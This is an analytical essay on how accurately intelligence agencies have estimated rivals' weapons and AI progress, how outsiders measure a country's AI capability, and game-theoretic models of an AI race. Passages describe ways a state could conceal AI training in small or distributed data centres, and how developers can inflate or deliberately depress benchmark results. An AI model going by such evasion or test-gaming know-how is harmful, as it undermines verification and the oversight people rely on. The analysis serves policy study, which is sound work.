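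Alex Bollfrass found nearly the opposite. He writes in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War were right well over 90 per cent of the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

Part of the disagreement comes from what scholars count. Suppose analysts report on a country every year for 20 years and exaggerate its progress twice. A scholar who gives each country one verdict may record an overestimate, while a scholar who scores each report will record 90 per cent accuracy. A sample limited to countries that sought the bomb also leaves out many correct reports that a country was not seeking it.

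Whether scholars classify an estimate as too high or too low can also depend on when they judge it. Montgomery counted North Korea among the overestimates, and in 2010 he thought the American warnings about its uranium enrichment looked dubious. The enrichment plant that Hecker saw that November makes the analysts' 2002 warning much more credible, though it does not prove that they had judged the programme's size correctly. Bollfrass lists North Korea as a country the United States underestimated.

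Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined estimates of countries' intentions rather than their progress. It scored close to 200 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether particular countries were seeking or would seek nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent were correct overall, but accuracy jumped from 39 per cent in 1957 to 92 per cent in 1960, according to the study's online appendix. The early errors were mostly false alarms about countries such as Canada, Italy and Japan, which could have built a bomb but did not. Miller credits the improvement to analysts learning from those errors. Satellites are an unlikely explanation, because they mostly photographed other countries and because government decisions can't be predicted from a photograph of a reactor.

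The counts suggest that American agencies were better at telling whether a country wanted the bomb, at least after 1960, than at predicting how many weapons a known rival would have in five years. Applying the same correction to every forecast of weapon numbers would not have fixed them.

### Errors that needed no deception

A rough test of whether concealment caused an error is whether the estimate would have been right if the rival had hidden nothing. Estimates of Soviet biological weapons and Israel's reactor at Dimona would probably have been much closer. The CIA was slow to identify the reactor, although the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* notes that other countries' agencies did even worse. Many of the other errors would have happened even if the rival had been completely open.

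In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The current American estimate was 4,325,000. Analysts had some reason to doubt him, because he was exaggerating his missile force. But when the CIA made the American armed services justify their figures, they often could not. In May a new estimate accepted his number as "substantially correct". The services had assumed that Soviet divisions were on average at 70 per cent of full strength, and most turned out to have about half that.

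Analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union would want what the United States wanted. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, while Soviet planners wanted many weapons to hit the NATO bases close to their borders. That is why American estimates in the 1950s were far too high for heavy bombers and far too low for medium ones. In 1954 analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 to refuel its medium bombers on the way to America, though its air force had never refuelled a plane in flight. It acquired about 70. In 1963 analysts admitted they had difficulty understanding why Moscow gave such priority to shorter-range forces, and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging.

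Estimates were also too high because analysts, like McNamara's planners, tended to assume the worst. Garthoff explains that they thought an underestimate might lead to defeat, whereas an overestimate would only lead the United States to build more weapons than it needed. They seldom considered that the Soviet Union might respond to those extra weapons by building more of its own.

Budgets probably influenced estimates too, as in the Air Force's missile-gap figures. Garthoff thinks institutional interest affected the CIA less than any other agency. But institutional interest cannot explain every error. In 1964 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 600 to 900 ICBMs by 1970, higher than the agreed estimate but still far too low.

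Some of that underestimate may have been a reaction to the missile gap, which had embarrassed the forecasters a few years earlier. Garthoff says that the low estimates of 1963 to 1968 made officials more alarmed about the growing Soviet force in the 1970s, when they came to overrate it.

Cullen Nutt has developed this idea into a theory, which Bakich (2019) summarises and criticises in *Article Review 119*. Nutt argues that an agency will lower its standard of proof after a recent failure to detect a weapons programme and raise it after a recent false alarm. After missing Libya's nuclear programme, Israeli intelligence urgently pursued its suspicions about Syria. The CIA had much the same information about Syria but had just been wrong about Iraq, and it held back until Israel shared its photographs of the reactor.

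Bakich finds the argument plausible but objects that it doesn't always hold. On that argument, missing the threat of the 11 September 2001 attacks should have made American agencies quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The agencies remained sceptical of those links, though political and defence officials believed in them.

Analysts may also be overconfident whatever the subject. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, Jeffrey Friedman found the same overconfidence that is common among the general public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements, though a short test is much easier than assessing a secret programme.

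### Western forecasts of Chinese AI

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that Americans were overrating Chinese AI, and that fear of losing to China was therefore a bad reason not to regulate AI. Some forecasts from before and after that article can be checked against what happened.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017, Eric Schmidt of Alphabet: China will have caught up by 2020 | No Chinese language model matched OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 | Too high |
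| The same speech: China will be better by 2025 | The best American models were still months ahead | Too high |
| March 2019, Allen Institute for AI: China will pass the United States in the most-cited tenth of AI papers in 2020 | China took the larger share of AI journal citations in 2020 | About right, on a similar measure |
| October 2021, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just left the Pentagon: America has no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years | American models still lead in late 2026 | Not due until 2036 at the earliest |
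| May 2024, Schmidt: America is two or three years ahead | DeepSeek's R1 came about four months after OpenAI previewed its first comparable model | Too low |

Toner and her colleagues were right about the models of their time. Chinese companies took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. But the research group Epoch AI later estimated China's average lag since 2023 at about seven months, so anyone who concluded in 2023 that China would stay years behind was soon wrong. By November 2024 Schmidt himself was saying publicly that China had caught up remarkably fast.

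The forecasts in the table tend to overestimate China before 2022 and underestimate it in 2024. Five forecasts, chosen because they were prominent and easy to date, cannot establish that observers "often" err in either direction, but they are some evidence that the errors have not always been in the same direction.

China did little to cause these mistakes. In 2017 Schmidt was partly repeating the milestones in Beijing's published AI plan, much as Americans in the 1980s had taken Japan's plan at face value. In 2024 many people expected American chip controls to hold China back more than they did. Some may also have assumed Chinese companies would need as much computing power as American ones to get similar results, which would be another case of expecting a rival to resemble oneself.

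Bollfrass's findings suggest that national AI capabilities will be hard to estimate. Intelligence about nuclear programmes was less accurate when they were large and complex, also produced civilian energy, or relied heavily on imports. It was more accurate when international inspectors were present. China's AI industry is large and mostly civilian, has depended on foreign chips, and has no international inspectors.

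### What a fair score would need

Each forecast would have to specify a date and a measure. "Ahead in AI" could refer to the best model, the number of papers, the supply of chips or the army's use of AI, and the Allen Institute and Schmidt could both have been right about different measures. About a fifth of the judgements Miller collected were too vague to score because the analysts had written that something "could" or "might" happen. In 2021 a US national commission on AI that Schmidt chaired gave a warning that no outcome could prove wrong, that China could surpass America within a decade if trends did not change.

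Forecasters would also have to give probabilities, and somebody would have to score many forecasts together. Friedman's example is a general who expects to win a battle and loses. Nobody can tell from one battle whether he judged badly or was unlucky. But if generals put their chance of winning at 70 per cent before each of a hundred battles, they should win about 70 of them.

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages over all the forecasts. Someone who had given China an 80 per cent chance of leading by 2025 would score 0.64 on that question, and someone who had said 20 per cent would score 0.04. Saying 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster has to score lower than that. For the countries that American officials had made intelligence priorities,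 Miller's analysts scored 0.52 in 1957 and 1958, worse than if they had said 50 per cent every time. From 1960 to 1966 they scored 0.065.

A forecast can change the outcome if governments act on the fear behind it. Schmidt's commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the United States imposed sweeping ones in October 2022. If those controls slowed China down, they may be why part of the forecast for 2025 failed. They don't explain why the forecast for 2020 failed, because they came later.

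The greatest difficulty in judging such estimates is finding out the truth. Historians could check estimates of the Soviet Union against opened archives and satellite photographs of missile silos. Outsiders can so far check estimates of Chinese AI only against what companies have released or the government has shown. If China had a more capable model in secret, today's estimates would be too low, and outsiders might not find out for decades unless someone defected.

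The people who score intelligence estimates should also have no stake in the result. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI, the project should include a division to track rivals' progress. The division would know what to look for, unlike the analysts who overlooked Iraq's calutrons. But like Air Force intelligence, it would belong to an organisation whose budget depended on the rival being close. Montgomery's main recommendation is to keep intelligence work separate from policy. An outside body that scored the division's forecasts every year would partly address both concerns.

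## Judging a country's AI capability from outside

Outsiders estimate a country's AI capability from things they can count or test, such as its chips, data centres, research papers and published models. A government or company can distort all of these indicators, some much more easily than others.

### Chips

The number of advanced chips a country's companies can use limits how large a model they can train and how many copies they can run, but it does not show how well they use the chips. The website *US vs China* cites Epoch AI figures for March 2025, which record computing clusters equivalent to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China. The figures cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, so they could miss most of either country's chips.

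Smuggling makes a country look weaker than it is. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The imported servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical for AI servers, so the gap would amount to roughly 21,000 to 40,000 machines. This does not prove smuggling, but comparing two countries' records of the same trade is a useful check because a smuggler would have to falsify both.

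Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. The White House has accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of training its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

Chip counts can make a country look stronger than it is if the chips are idle. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources were unused.

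### Data centres and electricity

An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 110,000 American homes. A site that size needs a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Analysts can estimate its power use from the number and size of the cooling units. A government could exaggerate by announcing a huge site and building only the shell, but later photographs would show that the equipment had never arrived.

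Smaller sites are much easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, and cites a 2023 estimate that roughly 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Most data centres do little AI work, so a secret cluster could occupy part of an ordinary one.

Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips could do the work of one cluster of 100,000 if developers could train a single model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become feasible, at an extra cost that a government could afford. They therefore recommend tracking the chips, starting at the factories that make them, of which there are fewer than 20, instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

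Efficiency gains also make AI projects harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If both trends continued for two years, a project that now needs 130 megawatts would need about 6. A state could use these gains to reach today's level of capability in secret, but not to lead the world, because its rivals would apply the same improvements to much larger clusters.

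### Algorithms, papers and people

Satellites cannot photograph a new training method, which may fit in a few pages, or a finished model, which takes up little storage. Kimi K3, one of the largest published models, has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about four bits each, or roughly 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think rivals can probably see much of each other's AI projects today because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

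Research papers reveal some methods, but counting them mostly measures activity. Chinese universities used to pay bonuses for publishing, which inflated the count until the government told them to stop in 2020. Citations and successful replications are harder to inflate. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, China has 74.2 per cent of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents.

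A laboratory can look weaker by not publishing, although stopping suddenly may attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

Staff movements can show which problems a company is working on and whose methods it may have learned. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. That counts against the idea that DeepSeek depended on people trained in America, but it is weak evidence of how good its next model would be. A company can publicise a famous recruit who does little work, or leave important researchers off its papers. Outsiders can compare author lists with conference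 programmes and professional profiles, but they will still miss people who work in secret.

### Benchmarks, open weights and paid access

Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for AI models, measure capability most directly. A developer can make its model look better by reporting only the benchmarks it does well on or by training the model on the test questions. The developer can also make a model look worse by getting it to fail on purpose, though competitors and customers would see the poor scores too.

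The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tries to prevent selective reporting by choosing its benchmarks in advance and keeping some of them private. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about 2 months.

CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

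The measured gap between two models depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44. An average dominated by easy tests would make the two look nearly equal.

Open-weight models are easier to check because testers can run them on their own machines. Paid access is less reliable, since a company can change the model behind its service without telling anyone, or give a suspected tester a better or worse version. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a downloaded copy of the Chinese model instead of using Z.ai's service. If a model is available only as a paid service, testers can at least buy access anonymously and repeat their tests later.

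Neither the popularity of a country's models nor its AI companies' revenue measures how capable its best model is, and the two give opposite impressions of China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's free, open-weight Qwen series. Yet Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

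### DeepSeek's training cost and chips

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people believed it had cost less than $6 million to develop. The figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. V3's training used 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. The report said that this total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000.

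Outsiders can roughly check the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI lists nearly the same figure. To do that many operations in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its maximum speed, which is plausible. But the number of tokens is also DeepSeek's own claim, so the check shows only that its figures are consistent with each other.

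People disputing how many chips DeepSeek had were partly comparing different things. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 chips of several types from that generation. Both figures could be right, since a company does not use every chip it has for one training run.

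The more serious allegation was that DeepSeek had chips that the United States barred from export to China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood it had about 50,000 H100s. That June a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of them and had tried to use shell companies to get around the export rules. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. No public evidence has settled the matter. DeepSeek would look efficient and Nvidia would avoid embarrassment if the stock was small and legal, while Washington would have a reason to enforce its controls more strictly if it was large and illegal.

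The US government could test what DeepSeek's R1 could do, regardless of what it had cost to train. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. In September 2025 the department published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, so cheap training had not made DeepSeek's models the cheapest to use. By 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

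### Moonshot's claims for Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that K3 performed "competitively" with one leading American model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and had "substantially outperformed" another, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* support the comparison with Fable 5 better than the one with Sol. K3 beat Fable 5 on 13 of 33 non-vision benchmarks and Sol on 24 of 34. Half of its wins over Sol were by less than two points. Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis largely confirmed Moonshot's results, according to The Decoder.

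Moonshot's notes also reveal a problem with some of the comparisons. On one long programming test, K3 scored 42 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 35. But on 35 per cent of the tasks, Fable 5 had triggered a fallback, a safety measure that can pass the work to a less capable model. Moonshot acknowledged that this might have lowered Fable 5's score. The result fairly reflected what customers would get from Fable 5, but it may have understated what the model itself could do.

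On 23 July the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills. The two agencies turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine: overall score | 32% | Significantly higher | 24% |
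| Same test: flaws that gave the model full control | 0 | 20 on average | Not stated |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network: average step reached | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Same attack: complete successes in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two | Not stated |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the simulation had no defenders. The agencies called their results preliminary and said their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark.

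Moonshot and the two governments could all be right, since K3 may be close to the frontier in office work and ordinary programming but well behind in hacking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cites the assessment as evidence that K3 is closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, although the assessment gives no figure in months.

All of these figures served somebody's interests. Moonshot was selling access to K3, so it benefited from comparisons with the best American products. The US government wanted to show that its policies were working, so a clear American lead suited it. McGuire wants to cut China off from American computing power, and his overall estimate of a 6-to-8-month lag supports that case by suggesting there is still a lead to protect. Britain has less at stake in American chip policy, which makes the joint assessment somewhat more credible. Moonshot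 also published K3's weights four days later, so anyone with enough chips could repeat the public benchmark.

### What a released model leaves out

A released model gives only a lower bound on its maker's capability. The company may have a better one that it is still testing or considers too dangerous or expensive to release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 38 per cent for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship public model until June. A foreign analyst who could test only Opus 4.8 would have seriously underestimated Anthropic. RANE (2026) notes that the rankings that put K3 near the top also left out Mythos.

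Even tests of a released model can underestimate its capability. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model six months after an equivalent American one. If the American company had kept its model in-house for four months before release, and the Chinese company had waited only one, the real gap would be nine months. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, makes a similar argument about Mythos and an earlier Kimi model. But if China were holding back its best model, the real gap could be smaller than the release dates suggest. Released models show only the minimum each country can do, so analysts cannot tell from them alone whether the true gap is larger or smaller than it appears.

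A released model is also a poor guide to what its maker could achieve alone. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of American models, as the White House alleges, the company has K3's capabilities but might struggle to make the next advance without a more advanced model to copy.

### The gap between the United States and China

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best released models about four to eight months behind America's. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and every model at its frontier since 2023 has been American. By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), said that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times.

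| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese and American models | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight and closed models | From January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Stanford, from users' votes on the Arena website | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
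| CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| Western experts' general estimate | September 2026 | About 6 months |
| *China Daily* | October 2026 | About 3% |

Stanford's result differs from Epoch's largely because Arena scores models by which of two answers users prefer. If the leading models score around 1,500 on Arena's scale, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, so users would choose the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Two models can give similar answers to everyday questions and still differ greatly on hard tasks.

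Percentages are also hard to convert into months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's figure fell from 9 to 6 per cent in one month, but this does not mean that China's lag in months shrank by a third. The conversion depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. The 8-point gap that Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models equals four months if the frontier advances two points a month, but eight months if it advances one. That gap is only a rough guide to China's lag, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

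Estimates may also vary with the skill tested. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The study covered only cybersecurity (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

The figures from autumn 2026 are less detailed. Just before Xi visited Washington in September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported the experts' estimate that Chinese models were about six months behind. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at a record low of about 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, so a small gap suited it. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag might reach nine months as the United States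 tightened chip controls and cracked down on distillation.

Six months is therefore a reasonable central estimate of China's lag in released models in late 2026, but it relies heavily on tests from the spring and summer. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so K3's strong results against July's American models may overstate how close China is.

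## How knowing a rival's progress changes an AI race

If the United States and China each knew how far the other had got, neither would panic over an imaginary lead. But a government that learns its rival is just behind may be alarmed and skip safety tests it would otherwise have run.

### If the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

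A win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
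| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. A weak team wins only when its rival is weak too, which is unlikely if μ is large. When both capabilities are public, even a very strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind, which happens more often than two weak teams meeting. With low enmity, teams can take less risk when capabilities are public than when they are private, because the leader has to worry only about a rival that is very close.

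In this model, the race is safest when competitors don't know their own capabilities, though few governments could choose not to know. The case against openness also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which means even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race.

### If luck also matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. A state with capability x and safety level s has performance k = x − s, and state i beats state j with probability

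e^(m k_i)/(e^(m k_i) + e^(m k_j)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 both states are equally likely to win, whatever the lead, and as m grows the model approaches the older one. If two states are evenly matched, one that cuts its safety level by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent when m is 2, and to 88 per cent when m is 20.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and both states start with complete safety. Each has an average payoff of 0.55, because it wins 1 half the time and gets 0.1 otherwise. If one state cut its safety to 0.9, its average payoff would fall to 0.54 if m is 2, but rise to 0.80 if m is 20. In the more decisive race, where m is 20, the rival will also cut its safety, and both will continue until a further cut is no longer worth the danger.

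That point is easy to find for equals. A small cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity η. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races that the state wins. The two effects balance when

s = 2/(mη),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With η at 0.9, equals choose complete safety when m is 2, but only 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20.

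Solving the same equations for unequal states gives the risk of disaster when both know the gap:

| m | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |

These percentages reflect the model's units and are not forecasts. In the model, learning of a large gap makes a decisive race much safer, mainly because the leader has room to take precautions. Learning that there is no gap makes it very dangerous. If m is 2, a gap adds a little risk because the weaker state takes fewer precautions to catch up.

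Whether openness is safer overall depends on how often each discovery happens. For an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and riskier above that. Openness does better in less decisive races because states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners, while states that cannot see their rivals' progress are slower to become more careful.

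The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had not made the speed of the American satellite programme a priority. After the launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, he hurried the programme. A test failed in December 1957, and the programme put a satellite in orbit in January 1958. This fits the prediction for close rivals that can see each other's progress. The paper uses the missile gap as its example of distant rivals that cannot see each other's progress, but the gap led the United States to build more missiles, which is not evidence that it built them carelessly.

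The atomic bomb is a closer match. American officials went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, an outcome their calculations had shown to be improbable. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

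### What a false claim would do

Neither model includes lying, so its effects have to be inferred. One way is to put a false belief into the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues and assume that the rival is completely convinced. Suppose two states are equal and one claims a lead of 1. The rival then changes its safety level as follows:

| Enmity | m | Rival thinks the states are level | Rival thinks it is behind by 1 |
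|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

A false claim to be ahead calms a rival that could accept losing. In the model, with enmity at 0.3, the claim would cut the risk of disaster from 67 to 28 per cent, after the state making it had adjusted its own precautions. A bitter rival stays reckless or becomes more so. Khrushchev's missile claims, for instance, probably added to the American build-up. A frightened rival might also launch a preventive attack, which the model leaves out.

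A false claim of parity is more dangerous. Suppose m is 20, enmity is 0.9 and a state that is behind by 1 convinces the leader that it has caught up. The leader cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.11, and the risk of disaster rises from 4 to 89 per cent. The lagging state's expected payoff also falls, from 0.10 to 0.01, so its government would need some other reason to make the claim, such as prestige or a better bargain. The leader's own companies and officials can create the same false belief by exaggerating how close the rival is.

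A deceptive state does much better by hiding its strength. If it has secretly caught up and the leader still thinks it is ahead by 1, the leader keeps to complete safety. The hidden state can then win more than nine times in ten with a safety level of 0.87, and the risk of disaster is only about 12 per cent. This works only if the leader is unsuspecting. A leader that knows its rivals have a reason to hide will guard against being overtaken, which may mean taking fewer precautions against accidents.

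Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people racing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps, paid more and added to their risk of a setback. Players tended to choose the unsafe option more when they were behind and less when they were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

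The finding about race position is fragile. It came from an exploratory analysis after the experiment failed to support its preregistered hypotheses, and it was not statistically significant in one version of that analysis. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

A state may know how capable its rival is today and still not know whether the rival is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two companies that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did, and suggested that the model might also apply to the United States and China. A company that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If each company would learn too slowly that the other had stopped,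 both may race until disaster, even though they would have stopped if they could see what the other was doing.

A modest improvement in monitoring a rival's progress could do harm. Each company suspects that its rival might never stop. If that suspicion is moderate and detection becomes somewhat faster, each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

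*Cooperating against Catastrophe* calculates the lead one side could gain by secretly breaking an agreement to keep AI development at the pace of safety research. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a side that cheats undetected for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Halving the time to detection would halve the lead.

### Kreps's case for a fast, open race

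In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that ambiguity is the main danger in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She argues that states will misjudge one another because progress lies in code and data, which outsiders cannot count the way they count missiles. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race in which each side could follow the other's progress would leave less time for such mistakes. She adds that AGI itself could help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

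Openness could reduce the risk of war by miscalculation, which is Kreps's concern, while increasing the risk of accidents, which is the subject of the racing models. Kreps recommends a fast, visible race. If that race were also close and decisive, it would be the most dangerous kind in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Her argument also depends on governments being able to see test results and the scale of training, though she accepts that a state betting on a temporary advantage may refuse to show them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which would also hinder public debate about the risks. If so, speed and openness are unlikely to occur together unless governments arrange it. Kreps makes a good case for openness but a weaker one for speed.

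### Whether information would change anyone's choice

Knowing a rival's progress matters less if each state would race whatever the other did. This is the case in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with such a game between the United States and China. In this game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the states end up sabotaging each other.

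Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which often helps players cooperate because they can punish a cheat later. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

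Other writers doubt that the prisoner's dilemma fits. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the comparison in its title, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race. A possible alternative is the stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both cooperate and one in which neither does.

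Fudenberg and Koh suggest that both sides could be right at different times. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from going further, each player advances whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, each would stop if it knew the other had. Proof that a rival has slowed would therefore be most useful to governments that already believe the danger is serious.

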